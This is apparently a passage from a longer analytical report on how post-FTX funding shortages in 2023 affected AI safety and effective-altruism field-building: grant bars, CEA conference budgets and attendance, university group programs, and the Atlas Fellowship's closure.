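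When Karnofsky set the new funding bar, he left room for Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending to roughly double before it would be on course to use up the capital in about 20 years. The organization chose to spread its spending over decades and could have spent more in 2023. It was also short-staffed. For most of that year, only one person there worked primarily on grants for technical safety research, and she held off on open calls for applications because she couldn't have kept up with them. But retraining grants mostly went through Zabel's team, which did run open calls, though it was understaffed too. The lack of technical grantmakers therefore explains delays to new research organizations better than it explains refusals to newcomers.

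Money was clearly a limit at the LTFF in the summer of 2023, because the fund couldn't pay for a backlog of grants that its managers had judged good enough. If it had lacked only evaluators, the backlog would have been unread applications.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) also lacked evaluators. Asya Bergal, its outgoing chair, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that managers typically worked on it 3 to 10 hours a week alongside other jobs, and that EA Funds had one full-time employee. In 2020 the LTFF handled 211 applications and made 34 grants. FTX's collapse brought more applications and made each decision harder, and Bergal thought the fund had become much less reliable since. Applicants waited an average of 54 days for a reply.

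Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, added that busy colleagues relied on their personal networks, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. More donations alone wouldn't fix this disadvantage for newcomers. Small grants also take a lot of work relative to their size. By one commenter's count, the median AI safety grant in 2022 was $19,000 at the LTFF and $239,000 at Open Philanthropy.

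The shortage did not last in this form. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), other funders had set up large programs for career-transition and field-building grants by the time the LTFF's managers closed it in 2026 to do other work.

### Why a flood of applications proves little

People who thought money was short in 2023 often pointed to two small funding rounds. The Nonlinear Network, which connects applicants with donors, received about 500 applications. Lightspeed Grants, a new program, received about 600 applications requesting roughly $150 million in total, and its initial $5 million could cover about 3% of that.

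But applying takes little effort, and funders turn down most applications even when they have plenty of money. The Future Fund accepted only about 4% of its applicants in 2022, and its bar was probably lower than the LTFF's in 2023. Some people also apply to several funders, although Nonlinear said that most of its applicants hadn't tried the LTFF or similar funds. Technology companies were also laying people off. Two commenters on Wentworth's post had left Waymo and Amazon that year, amid layoffs at both, and moved into AI safety. A growing queue of applicants can mean that more people want to enter the field.

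A better test is to compare the money available with the cost of the applications that would have succeeded a year earlier. One of Lightspeed's evaluators did roughly this. He found $15 million to $20 million of grants that met the bar he had used in the past, and expected the round to give away $5 million to $10 million. Good projects therefore needed 1.5 to 4 times the money available, which is a real shortage but much smaller than the 30-fold gap based on all requests.

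### What rejected applicants did next

Grantmakers know which applications they would have funded with another million dollars, and the LTFF's ladder, scores and list of near misses all show that some were from people trying to enter AI safety. Grantmakers know less about what happened to those people afterwards. A rejected applicant might find another funder, retrain in the evenings, take a job at an AI company or give up, and the field loses a researcher in only some of these cases. Similarly, when a training program fails to raise money, as AI Safety Camp did, the field doesn't necessarily lose its would-be students, since they can apply elsewhere.

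A few people described their own situations in public comments. One had looked for work at safety organizations and for money to do independent research, and had ended up at a company working on AI capabilities, the research that makes AI systems more powerful. Another decided not to seek funding for now and to treat his safety research as volunteer work for at least six months. A third leaned towards keeping safety work to a few hours a week while trying to earn enough to donate. A fourth read the LTFF's ladder and thought "it’s a bad idea to fund me", a reaction Parikh had worried about when he published the list of near misses.

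None of the four said they would have received a grant under the 2022 bar. In 2023 the LTFF planned to have outsiders evaluate grants it had made, but it announced no similar plan to follow up on applications it had rejected. It generally gave rejected applicants no feedback, so someone who had scored 2.8 could not tell how close they had come to being funded.

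## What conference budgets show

Conference spending is easier to trace than what happened to rejected applicants, because CEA ran or supported most of the events and published many of its costs. Around December 20, 2022, about six weeks after FTX collapsed, CEA announced that it expected to spend less on events in the coming year. Its events team gave much the same three reasons that Open Philanthropy had given for raising its funding bar: the FTX collapse, a drop in Open Philanthropy's assets, and a growing number of projects competing for grants. The team called the growing competition a good thing.

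The team expected to give fewer travel grants and to stop serving three meals a day. It might also charge people with higher incomes more for tickets and go back to unpaid volunteers, after paying its helpers at the last two EA Globals. It might limit the size of some events, too. Until then, CEA had accepted everyone above a certain standard.

This mattered to AI safety because many of the people at these conferences wanted to work on it. CEA's events team later wrote that its Bay Area conferences had always drawn people focused on catastrophic risks, and on AI safety in particular. The regional EAGx conferences, which local people organize with CEA's support, also helped people enter the field. CEA's *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?* (2023) quotes an attendee of EAGxSingapore 2022 who credited it with their funding for independent alignment research and with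 the courage to apply to MATS, which accepted them.

### Where the money went

EA Global San Francisco cost $3.6 million in 2022, more than any other event CEA had run. The Bay Area event of February 2023 cost $2 million. In *How much do EAGs cost (and why)?*, CEA (2023) also itemized its London conference of May 2023. These figures exclude CEA's staff, software and offices, which would add about 25%.

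| EA Global London 2023 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Catering | £739,680 | 38% |
| Venue | £532,918 | 27% |
| Audiovisual and recording | £170,976 | 9% |
| Travel grants | £110,000 | 6% |
| Printing and signs | £106,658 | 5% |
| Production company's fee | £98,810 | 5% |
| Furniture hire | £33,611 | 2% |
| Other | £161,317 | 8% |
| Total | £1,953,970 | 100% |

Venue rules limited how much CEA could save on catering. Large venues usually insist on their own caterers, mark up the food to keep the quoted rent low, and set a minimum that the customer must spend. The venue for EA Global Boston, in October 2023, charged $65 a head for dinner and $8 for a cup of tea. Serving every meal there would have cost about $1 million. CEA planned three meals and a few snacks for $550,000, and the venue's minimum was $540,000. Serving fewer meals therefore saved about $450,000, but further cuts would have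 saved only about $10,000 more.

Travel grants cost much less and had more effect on who could attend. Ben West, CEA's interim head in 2023, put the average grant for an EA Global at $1,100. At that rate, London's £110,000 would have paid for about 125 people, or one attendee in twelve. A Boston dinner for 1,000 people cost as much as travel grants for 59 people.

In November 2023, West listed travel grants among the things CEA probably couldn't afford without new donors. He thought CEA could usefully spend another $295,000 a year on them, enough for about 270 trips to EA Globals or, at an average of $350 each, about 840 trips to EAGx events.

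Cutting a travel grant didn't always reduce attendance, since some recipients would have come anyway. According to CEA's *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025), people used only 70 to 75% of approved travel support in the past, but about 98% for London in 2025, after CEA tried to direct the money to people who couldn't attend without it.

CEA could also make travel cheaper by answering applicants sooner. One commenter on the December notice knew Australians who had applied about 90 days before a 2022 conference and heard back only 30 to 40 days before it. Another found flights from London to San Francisco for £400 to £500 two months ahead, compared with £1,500 or more at short notice. Booking early on that route would save about as much as an average grant. CEA introduced a single application for all three EA Globals of 2023 so that people could book early.

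CEA also considered raising ticket prices to cover more of its costs. It had charged $200 for a place that cost it $1,500, and in August 2023 it was considering charging perhaps $500 for a place that cost $1,000, with discounts for students and people on low incomes. One commenter worried that newcomers would find $500 hard to justify before they knew what a conference was worth to them, and suggested a discount for first-timers.

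### Why the savings came late

CEA had booked the Bay Area and London venues for 2023, and much of the equipment, before FTX collapsed. It could cancel dinners and refuse travel grants within weeks, but it still owed the rent. So the early cuts fell partly on small items that attendees noticed, and CEA could make big savings only when it signed new contracts. It signed the Boston contract after the collapse, and the staff member who wrote the August post regretted not having thought harder about it.

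The bigger savings came in 2024. CEA moved the London conference to another venue and spent $800,000 on rooms and food for about 1,400 people, according to CEA's *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA Events Team* (2024). The year before, it had spent $1.7 million for about 1,500 people. In Boston, CEA kept the same venue but negotiated harder and dropped two dinners, which saved more than $260,000. Removing one stage there saved another $55,000. Every EA Global that year cost less than $1.5 million.

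The average cost per attendee fell from about $2,000 in 2023 to $1,600 in 2024. Attendees also paid a larger share, $675,000 in total, up from $282,000, so the cost to CEA's donors fell further, from $1,900 to $1,300 per attendee.

The cost of EAGx events also fell, from about $845 per attendee to $580. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), the accounts of CEA's British parent charity, reports that "per-attendee costs" fell from about $900 to about $600, but doesn't name the type of conference. Those amounts fit EAGx events and are far too low for EA Globals. The charity's total spending fell by 39% in the year to June 2024, but this doesn't show how CEA's budget changed, because the charity also housed 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact and several other projects, some of which left during the year.

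### CEA's spending as a whole

A CEA staff member wrote in 2025 that CEA spent $6.9 million in 2021 and $25.1 million in 2023. In late 2023, CEA had estimated that it spent $4.8 million to $5.8 million less that year than in 2022. Together, these figures imply that it spent about $30 million to $31 million in 2022.

| Year | CEA's spending | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.9M | |
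| 2022 | $30M–$31M (inferred) | More than four times as high |
| 2023 | $25.1M | −16% to −19% |
| 2024 | $19M–$20M (inferred) | About −20% to −24% |

The first three rows appear to be on the same basis. CEA budgeted $31.4 million for 2023, and West reported in November that spending was running about 20% below that, or about $25.1 million. The 2024 figure is less certain. *Stewardship*, CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, describes a cut of $5.9 million, or 24%, which leaves about $19.2 million. *CEA is growing again* (2026) puts comparable spending in 2025 at $20.5 million, up 0.4%, which implies about $20.4 million for 2024.

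CEA's 2023 spending was more than three and a half times its 2021 level, but between a sixth and a fifth lower than in 2022. The comparison with 2021 is partly misleading because the pandemic was still restricting travel that year, and CEA held one in-person EA Global and no EAGx events. In 2023 it held three EA Globals and supported ten EAGx events.

CEA spent about 20% less in 2023 than it had planned. It said its budget at the start of the year still reflected its intentions from before FTX collapsed. If that was the $31.4 million budget, CEA had planned to spend only slightly more than in 2022, so its spending fell short of the plan by almost the same amount as it fell from 2022.

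CEA saved money by spending less on hotels, caterers and contractors, and by putting off hiring until it had a permanent chief executive. Almost none of the saving came from cutting core staff, who numbered 37 both at the end of 2022 and when CEA gave its estimate late in 2023. Salaries were only about a fifth of spending, and half the 2023 budget was for events.

#### The funding gap for 2024

In November 2023, West asked donors to fill a $3.6 million gap in CEA's 2024 budget. He used a low estimate of that budget, $28.2 million. He assumed that Open Philanthropy would pay 80% of it, as it had in 2023, and that other established donors would give about $2 million.

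CEA spent far less than $28.2 million in 2024. Under the same assumptions about donors, the gap would have been $3 million with a budget equal to 2023's actual spending, and $1.8 million with a budget of $19.2 million. The $3.6 million gap was therefore based on what CEA hoped to do, and a good deal less would have kept its conferences going.

One commenter argued that CEA still had projects that had made sense only when FTX money seemed unlimited, and that asking donors to rescue travel grants let it avoid closing weaker projects. He didn't accuse anyone of doing this on purpose, since letting colleagues go is hard. He said he would change his mind if CEA's staff and budget were no larger than before FTX. CEA replied with figures for 2021, which showed that both had grown. That doesn't prove that the extra spending was wasteful, but CEA cut about another $5 million in 2024, mostly from events,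 which suggests that it could have saved more in 2023 if it had been free of its old contracts.

### What attendees lost

At the Bay Area conference in February 2023, an early test of cheaper events, CEA served no dinner on Saturday or Sunday. Most people left at about 6 p.m. and didn't come back. At earlier conferences, many had stayed until closing at 10.

But attendees reported about as many new connections as at conferences with dinner, and booked about as many meetings. CEA counts a connection when an attendee has met someone they would feel comfortable asking for a favor. Much of the networking happens in half-hour meetings arranged in advance, so an evening of casual talk may add fewer connections than you might expect from four hours. It may also lead to friendships or changes of mind that aren't counted. CEA judged the event a bit worse without dinner but thought the saving was worth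 it.

In August 2023, CEA hoped to keep much of the value of its conferences at about 75% of the cost. The 2024 results are fairly encouraging. Attendees made slightly fewer connections on average than in 2023, but the figure was still the second-highest on record. They were also more willing to recommend the event than in 2023, giving it an average score of about 8.8 out of 10. The score was 9.02 in 2022, before the cuts, so satisfaction seems to have dipped in 2023 and then partly recovered. CEA had predicted that serving fewer meals and giving fewer travel grants might lower its ratings.

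The number of connections is harder to compare with 2022. *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023* reports more than 36,000 connections from about 1,200 survey respondents, or 30 each. The 2024 average was about nine. CEA probably scaled up the 2022 answers to cover all attendees, in which case the 2022 average would also be about nine per person.

These scores come from people who were admitted, could afford the trip and answered a survey, so they exclude anyone who stayed home for lack of a travel grant. CEA also heard that some people it wanted at its conferences weren't applying, because they doubted that their attendance would justify the cost. It asked them to let its staff decide that.

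Even a steady number of connections wouldn't show that conferences change careers. *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees* (2024) found that attendees of a regional event behaved and thought no differently half a year later. If a typical attendee changes little, much of a conference's value must come from a few people like the one who went from Singapore to MATS, and losing one of them would hardly change an average.

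### Retreats

CEA also paid for small retreats, and in July 2023 it announced that it would wind down those grants. Past recipients included a retreat for students of AI governance and a French meeting on existential risk. CEA attributed the decision partly to the FTX bankruptcy and a higher funding bar. It also said that other funders paid for such events and that it wanted to support more events on particular causes. It chose to cut retreats in particular because it had found, in its own study, that they were poor value compared with EAGx conferences.

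The head of CEA's community events program compared seven retreats with the EAGx conferences of the second half of 2022. He surveyed about 500 attendees three to eight months afterwards. Including staff time, the retreats cost $1,573 per person and the conferences $880, but people made about seven connections at either kind of event. He then asked the organizers what they would have done without CEA's money, and estimated that 35% of the retreats' value would have existed anyway, compared with 16% for the conferences. By that estimate, each additional connection cost $310 at a retreat and $152 at a conference.

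He also scored the results attendees reported from the event, on a scale from 1 point (being inspired to take an opportunity more seriously) to 50 (starting a project). Each point cost $1,711 at retreats and $1,219 at conferences. He capped every score at 5 after a commenter suspected that the few very high scores explained the difference. This raised the conferences' cost per point to $1,639 and nearly eliminated their advantage. Overall, he was about 75% confident that EAGx events were the better value.

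Several commenters objected that CEA had picked expensive retreats. EA Netherlands had spent at most €260 per person on each of its first three retreats, not counting staff time. Its attendees made fewer connections, 4.6 on average, but dividing cost by connections gives at most about €57 per connection, compared with $124 at the EAGx events and $231 at CEA's retreats. These figures don't adjust for connections that would have happened anyway. EA Belgium held its 2023 retreat in a volunteer's house and garden and spent €190 in total, all on food.

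The objection is strong, and the study's author later accepted much of it. In a discussion of *Against (most) community retreats* (2025), he wrote that heavy spending in 2022 had probably inflated the costs in his sample. Another participant calculated median costs for retreats that CEA had funded through its support for local groups, and got $137 per person for university groups and $214 for city and national groups.

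Conferences could also be run cheaply. The organizers of EAGxCambridge estimated that their March 2023 conference cost about £53 ($67) per connection. EAGxNYC produced even more connections per person that summer, about 10.8, but its New York venue, booked at short notice, was expensive. The figures suggest that a low-budget event of either kind produces connections at a lower cost than an expensive event of the other kind, and that CEA's study mostly measured how freely people spent in 2022.

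Connections may also be the wrong thing to count. One commenter who had been to about five conferences said that six months later he would ask almost nobody from them for a favor, but he still considered nearly everyone from a retreat a decade earlier a friend. Online conferences also do better on cost per connection, since they cost CEA only $50 to $80 per person and produced about half as many connections as in-person ones. CEA kept some events in person because its staff thought people were much less likely to make a big career change after a virtual event.

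Ending the retreat grants saved little, since the seven retreats cost about $190,000 before staff time, less than 1% of CEA's spending in 2022. CEA also put money into meetings on specific risks. Its Summit on Existential Security, for people established or rising in the field, drew 168 people in 2023 and 213 in 2024. CEA devoted the 2024 Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks. These meetings fit the view that some money moved from general community-building towards AI safety, although the summit was of little use to beginners.

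### Attendance

In early 2023, CEA expected about 1,000 people at each EA Global that year, down from 1,300 to 1,500 in 2022, mainly because it was giving fewer travel grants. Attendance in London exceeded that forecast by half. We can estimate total attendance for 2023 from the later report on costs. Attendees paid $282,000, which covered 4.7% of the program's costs, so the three events cost about $6 million. At $2,000 per person, that means about 3,000 attendees. The same method gives a figure about 8% too low for 2024, so the true number for 2023 may be closer to 3,300.

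| Year | Places filled at EA Globals | Different people at EA Globals | EAGx events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,900–4,500 | — | 9 |
| 2023 | 3,000–3,300 (estimate) | — | 10 |
| 2024 | 2,870 | 2,294 | 11 |
| 2025 | about 3,700 (estimate) | 2,943 | — |

The two middle columns count places and people separately, because someone who goes to two conferences in a year fills two places. The number of people grew by 28% from 2024 to 2025. Comparing the 2,870 places in 2024 with the 2,943 people in 2025 would wrongly give growth of 3%. The estimate for 2025 assumes that people went to as many conferences each as in 2024.

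EA Global attendance fell by 26 to 36% between 2022 and 2024. CEA's strategy describes the declines in many of its programs as modest, but this one seems larger than that. The number of EAGx events kept rising, but they seem to have become smaller. The 2022 events in CEA's retreat study had a total attendance of 3,568 in half a year, while 2,866 different people went to an EAGx in all of 2024. The size of the fall is uncertain because the 2022 figure may include an online conference and counts people once for each event they attended.

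The cuts can't explain all of this. FTX's collapse also damaged EA's reputation, and CEA chose not to pursue growth in 2024. The recovery in 2025 suggests that CEA's budget wasn't the main limit by then, because comparable spending barely rose that year. EA Global London drew 1,596 people that June, the most at any EA Global until then, according to CEA's *A reflection on EA Global London 2025* (2025). CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* adds that the conference had the lowest cost per attendee in four years and that CEA hadn't lowered its admission standard.

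## What university group programs reported

Student groups reach people earlier in their careers than conferences do, and they cost far less to run. After FTX collapsed, CEA kept mentoring about 100 student organizers each semester but paid far fewer of them. Over the same period, AI safety groups, which had been rare, spread to dozens of campuses.

### How a group works and what it costs

Gabriel Mukobi, who later got the LTFF's tuition grant for Stanford, came to AI safety through the university's general EA group. He cared mainly about animal welfare when he joined. In the summer of 2022, he announced a separate group, Stanford AI Alignment. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) describes his plan to recruit a broad range of students and "funnel" the most promising ones onwards. In September 2022, he emailed student mailing lists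 about a student-led seminar that counted for course credit, offering free bubble tea to anyone who came to the half-hour introduction. By July 2023, 100 students had completed the group's introductory and intermediate discussions.

Most AI safety groups start newcomers on a "fellowship", a reading course that typically lasts six to eight weeks and often uses BlueDot Impact's curriculum. In *AI Safety University Organizing*, organizers from 13 groups advise printing the readings and setting aside session time to read them, because many participants don't read at home. They also recommend good food, which keeps people coming. Students who finish can join the group's socials, retreats and paper discussions, and organizers refer them to research programs such as MATS.

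Open Philanthropy gave one American group's budget as a typical example: about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat, or $7,500 in all. The funder's later terms list pay of $21 to $27 an hour for American undergraduates. At that rate, one organizer working ten hours a week over a 30-week academic year would cost another $6,300 to $8,100. Most of the people Open Philanthropy funded worked 15 hours a week or less. A student could get the full-time maximum of $80,000 only by taking a year off to organize in an expensive city.

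Open Philanthropy had spent nearly $500 million on AI, EA and existential risk over eight years. Less than 5% of that, or under $25 million, went to student groups, courses and similar activities, so cutting them could save only a small share of the total.

The stipends seem to have helped. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, reports surveys in which organizers said stipends made them more motivated and effective and led them to put in more hours. Some couldn't have organized a group without one. Rose called the average effect substantive but not enormous, though this is based on organizers' own assessments of the value of their pay.

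It's harder to tell how much a group's losses hurt the field. In research that Bergal and Zabel cited in 2022, people doing work that Open Philanthropy valued gave student groups about 4 to 5% of the credit they gave to all EA and related sources. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students to start new groups, cites a 2023 survey in which university groups were the most common career influence among people working on catastrophic risks. Both findings can be true, since student groups may have influenced many people a little while other things influenced them more.

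### A change that came before the collapse

In April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed, CEA ended its program for "focus universities", a set of top universities where it had paid and advised organizers. It referred organizers who wanted to be paid to Open Philanthropy's new fellowship.

CEA said its team had tried to serve new student groups, established groups at top universities, and city and national groups all at once, and had done least well with the established university groups. Full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated CEA's help at 4.2 out of 7 on average, and help from others at 5.1. CEA also thought that Open Philanthropy was better placed to fund these groups, and that its own presence was discouraging others from trying new approaches.

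None of these reasons was a shortage of money, so this change shouldn't count as a 2023 cut. Open Philanthropy took over paying these organizers from CEA, so a drop in CEA's spending on top universities after 2022 doesn't mean that the groups there received less.

### CEA's support for new groups

CEA kept its University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP), which gave students starting an EA group a mentor, training and usually a stipend. The program supported 32 groups in the six months or so before the April 2022 announcement. The fall 2022 round, which began before the collapse, included 63 groups in 21 countries, according to CEA's review of the round.

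In 2023 CEA added full rounds of the Organizer Support Program (OSP), which offered existing groups mentoring without a stipend. CEA merged the two programs late that year. *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?* (Pijpers, McCurdy and colleagues, 2023) gives the figures for 2023, and *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up to?* (CEA Groups Team, 2024) gives those for 2024.

| Round | Groups in UGAP | Organizers in UGAP | UGAP organizers with a stipend | Organizers in OSP | All organizers |
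|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2022 | 63 | about 112 | 104 | — | about 112 |
| Spring 2023 | 26–27 | 33–42 | 33 | 70 | 103–112 |
| Fall 2023 | 29 | 43 | 36 | 68 | 111 |
| Spring 2024 | merged | merged | none guaranteed | 98 | 98 |
| Fall 2024 | merged | merged | none guaranteed | 97 | 97 |

CEA published two counts of organizers for spring 2023. The lower count equals the number of organizers with stipends, so it may leave out unpaid organizers.

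The number of organizers with a mentor hardly changed in 2023, but the number with a stipend fell by about two-thirds. Mentoring also became less intensive for many organizers. UGAP mentors had met organizers weekly for one to three months and then every two weeks, while CEA could limit OSP mentoring to three weeks.

Pijpers and colleagues gave reduced funding as one reason for the smaller numbers. In September 2023 they wrote that their bar for organizers had gone up "due to the decrease in funding in the space", and that they were turning away some people they would ideally have supported. This is the clearest statement from any student-group program that it turned people away because of the funding shortage.

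It doesn't account for the whole drop, however. Spring rounds may be smaller anyway, and CEA expected the next fall round to be larger. Comparing fall 2022 with fall 2023 avoids that problem and shows 62% fewer UGAP organizers. But perhaps 20% of the fall 2022 organizers already had experience and would have gone into OSP a year later. Without them, the number of new organizers fell 52%, from about 90 to 43. CEA had also planned to spend less staff time on UGAP, 0.6 of a full-time job instead of 0.9, and had dropped a two-week starter course that came before the program.

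Judging by the application figures, the higher bar seems to have had some effect. UGAP got 54 applications in spring 2023 and accepted 61 to 78% of them, depending on which count of participants is right. In the fall it got 85 and accepted 51%. At the spring rate, CEA would have taken 52 to 66 organizers instead of 43, so between 9 and 23 people may have missed out because of tougher selection. This is a rough guess, since the fall applicants may have been weaker. CEA said the reason for most rejections was that applicants weren't yet skilled or comfortable enough in discussing complicated EA ideas.

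UGAP supported 29 groups in fall 2023, less than half as many as a year earlier but close to the 32 it had supported around the start of 2022.

CEA's small grants for snacks, banners, books and similar expenses also fell, by 63%. CEA gave $329,809 to 91 groups between August 2022 and June 2023, and $122,077 to 52 groups in the same months a year later. Some groups may instead have got this money from Open Philanthropy, which paid for the same things and set fewer rules about what they could buy.

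CEA kept some of its support for university groups. It took 38 new organizers on a retreat in the fall 2022 round and held another for 37 organizers in January 2024, and its university team grew from three people to four. It suspended guaranteed stipends in late 2023, saying the money could do more good elsewhere. Organizers could still ask Open Philanthropy for pay, although its standard for funding was usually a little higher than CEA's.

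### Open Philanthropy's fellowship

The University Organizer Fellowship became the main source of pay for student organizers. According to CEA, it covered group expenses and both part-time and full-time organizers. It was open to EA groups and groups on particular subjects at any university.

The University Organizer Fellowship would be the best place to look for a cut in 2023, but Open Philanthropy publishes only a running total of its awards. The program began in 2022 and had awarded about $5.9 million by April 2024 and about $7.6 million by June 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship*.

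The April 2024 total is consistent with either a cut or growth in 2023. Open Philanthropy could have awarded $3 million in 2022, $2 million in 2023 and $0.9 million in early 2024, or $1.5 million, $3.5 million and $0.9 million over the same periods.

The grants database makes this worse by listing all $7.6 million under a single award date, September 2022. Adding up its grants by year therefore puts none of the money in 2023, which slightly exaggerates the fall in capacity-building grants.

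Open Philanthropy made a clear cut at the end of 2024, when it passed EA groups back to CEA and stopped accepting their applications. It also stopped offering stipends to undergraduates at groups of any kind. By then CEA was funding only two full-time organizers of EA university groups.

Rose attributed this to Open Philanthropy's wish to run fewer small-grant programs and to organizers' reports that other students often took a mildly or moderately negative view of the stipends. Undergraduates who run clubs in other fields are rarely paid. Rose did not cite a lack of money, called the decision difficult, and said that the funder still valued student groups as highly as before.

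Oliver Habryka, the LTFF manager, thought dropping the stipends was a mistake. He argued that if stipends were a cost-effective way to get good organizers, dropping them to look frugal wasted money, and organizers would find that harder to explain to new members than the stipends. Another commenter replied that nobody had shown stipends to be cost-effective, and that although paid organizers might work more, a group that wants to attract altruistic students may lose some of its appeal if it pays its leaders.

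Rose's surveys support parts of both arguments but don't show how the gain in effort compares with the damage to reputation. Losing funding would most affect students who need to earn money. One organizer wrote that a part-time grant was the most important factor in helping her set up her group, because she couldn't have combined that work with her studies and a job.

### The spread of AI safety groups

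In August 2022, Bergal and Zabel knew of relatively few student groups devoted to AI safety or similar subjects. Students had founded the Harvard AI Safety Team in spring 2022. The Harvard Crimson reported that by March 2023 the team had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, and about 50 more students in its fellowship.

By July 2023, AI safety groups had started on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, all within the previous year and a half, according to a newspaper story. Students on Open Philanthropy's fellowship led many of them. The count of 20 may be too low, because the same story says Open Philanthropy had helped support "dozens" of AI safety clubs in the past year. In December, *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023) described dozens of active groups. By autumn 2024, there were about 70 university groups.

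These counts don't all cover the same kinds of groups, but the number of groups clearly grew in 2023, while CEA was paying fewer people to start EA groups. Grants made some of this growth possible. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, probably helped too, since it let students see for themselves how capable AI was becoming. In spring 2023, Mukobi recruited with emails full of links to recent warnings about AI.

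CEA began mentoring organizers of AI safety groups in 2023 because nobody else was coordinating support for them. In February 2024 it hired Agustín Covarrubias to turn this work into a separate organization. CEA said that AI safety groups had copied EA groups' methods, some of which didn't transfer well. AI safety groups needed more technical training, for example, and could appeal to students with no interest in EA. CEA also wanted its own team to concentrate on groups that introduce EA as a whole.

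The new organization, Kairos, became independent that August. It accepted 35 organizers from 31 groups in its first round of mentoring, and Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project* records a grant of $886,285 for Kairos's work with groups. When Kairos took over the funding of AI safety groups in 2025, it promised to keep grants at similar levels, though without stipends for undergraduates. By 2026 it was supporting more than 100 organizers a semester. That year it raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to cover all its programs for two years.

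### Where AI safety groups took over

At some leading American universities, AI safety groups had probably become a bigger source of newcomers to the field than EA groups by 2024. Stanford's AI safety group had put 100 students through its discussions in about a year. In *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*, CEA Groups Team, Joris and colleagues (2024) were pleased that almost all of the ten EA groups they were helping at top universities had more than 20 sign-ups for their introductory courses that autumn. The comparison is loose, because the Stanford figure covers more than one course and some students may have taken two. But the EA sign-ups include many people who will end up working on something else or nothing related, whereas everyone in an AI safety course is learning about AI safety.

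AI safety groups also reached people whom general EA groups might never have attracted. According to *AI Safety University Groups*, about 30 of the 33 students in a 2022 AI safety course at Georgia Tech had no previous contact with the EA group that ran it.

Elsewhere, there were often too few AI safety groups to replace EA groups. In its December 2022 census, CEA counted 150 active university EA groups, more than twice the number of AI safety groups two years later. Most AI safety groups were in the United States, but only 4 of the 29 new EA groups in CEA's fall 2023 round were. A student who would have joined a new EA group in India or Brazil was unlikely to find an AI safety group at the same university. Even in the United States, only 37 of the top 100 universities had an AI safety group by mid-2026.

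How much this matters depends on where future researchers come from. In Rose's 2020 survey, four famous universities received about half the credit that people gave to student groups, which suggests that the field lost little when CEA started fewer groups elsewhere. CEA's university team has responded to this kind of argument by saying that most talented people don't attend top universities, and that those who don't are less likely to enter the field without a group. Both claims are plausible, but CEA has published too little about what members of its newer groups did afterward for anyone to test the second.

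Many AI safety groups began as part of EA groups, where students like Mukobi first learned about AI risk. When such a student leaves to found an AI safety group, the EA group loses an organizer, but the field may gain many more recruits. Fewer new EA groups in 2023 could have led to fewer founders of AI safety groups a year or two later, but the number of AI safety groups kept growing.

Growth in university groups doesn't prove that more people took jobs in AI safety. Kairos identified about 80 people who had gone into full-time AI safety work after its programs, but that count includes people from a large research training program as well as student groups. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the EA groups that CEA supported in 2022.

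## What closure announcements show

Some organizations shut down in 2023, and a few of their leaders publicly explained why. These explanations help show whether the leaders would have continued with more money, which grant records can't show. But leaders usually wrote them for supporters and funders, so it helps to compare them with the funding the organization received and what happened to the people it served.

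### The Atlas Fellowship

The Atlas Fellowship brought high-school students from around the world together for 11 days of workshops on reasoning, AI and global problems, and gave them scholarships. In 2022 it received $5 million from each of the two big funders, Open Philanthropy (through CEA) and the Future Fund.

Atlas ran five sessions that year, four in Berkeley and one in the UK, according to Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, a summary of its tax filings. The 106 students who attended (Atlas's website lists 111) cost the program $2.9 million, or about $27,000 each. That total can't include the full scholarships of $50,000 each, which would have come to $5.3 million. A critical forum post from 2022, *Atlas Fellowship*, put the total prizes on offer at $6.74 million, including a $1 million fund for students' projects.

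Open Philanthropy kept funding the Atlas Fellowship after FTX collapsed. Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship* records a $1.8 million grant in December 2022, and Good Ventures lists another $2 million in April 2023. The $3.8 million total was 62% less than Atlas had raised before the collapse. *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2023) announced $10,000 scholarships for the program's second year. Atlas scheduled two summer sessions of roughly 20 to 30 students each and said it would add two more late in the year if enough good candidates applied.

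In November 2023, the Atlas Fellowship announced that it would run no more programs. A co-founder gave three reasons in its *November 2023 Update* (2023). Funders now seemed unlikely to pay for the expansion he had hoped for, to "hundreds of talented students per year". The program had helped students take on ambitious projects, but less than he had hoped. And AI was advancing so fast that he and other staff thought they would do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

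The first reason concerns money to grow rather than money to survive. At the 2022 cost per student, a program for 100 students with $10,000 scholarships, plus the $1,000 that Atlas promised to each of up to 100 finalists, would cost about $3.8 million, which is what Open Philanthropy gave after the collapse. A program for 300 students would cost about $11 million. These figures are rough, since first-year costs include setup and the $2.9 million may include part of the scholarships. Still, Atlas could probably have paid for another year at its existing size. The co-founder might have accepted staying small if the results had been better, or if he hadn't wanted to do something else.

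Nothing replaced Atlas directly. The co-founder pointed disappointed applicants to Atlas's book list and other resources. In 2024, according to Impala, the organization paid out $688,100 in scholarships it had already awarded and gave $10,000 to a Swiss nonprofit, but ran no programs. Grantable's *Atlas Fellowship Program* looks like a copy of the old website with the year changed. It lists 2026 sessions on the same days as the 2023 sessions and gives a nine-digit phone number that is obviously a placeholder.

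Atlas's closure was probably a small loss to AI safety, at least for the first few years. Applicants were 13 to 19, so most were years away from a job. One 2022 fellow said the sessions on AI had inspired him to help draft a proposal for an international AI verification agency. But the Center for AI Safety had estimated that Atlas produced far less research per dollar than programs for university students. Atlas's staff also planned to move into AI safety immediately, so closing the program may have added more people to the field in 2024 than running it would have.

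### The Lightcone Offices

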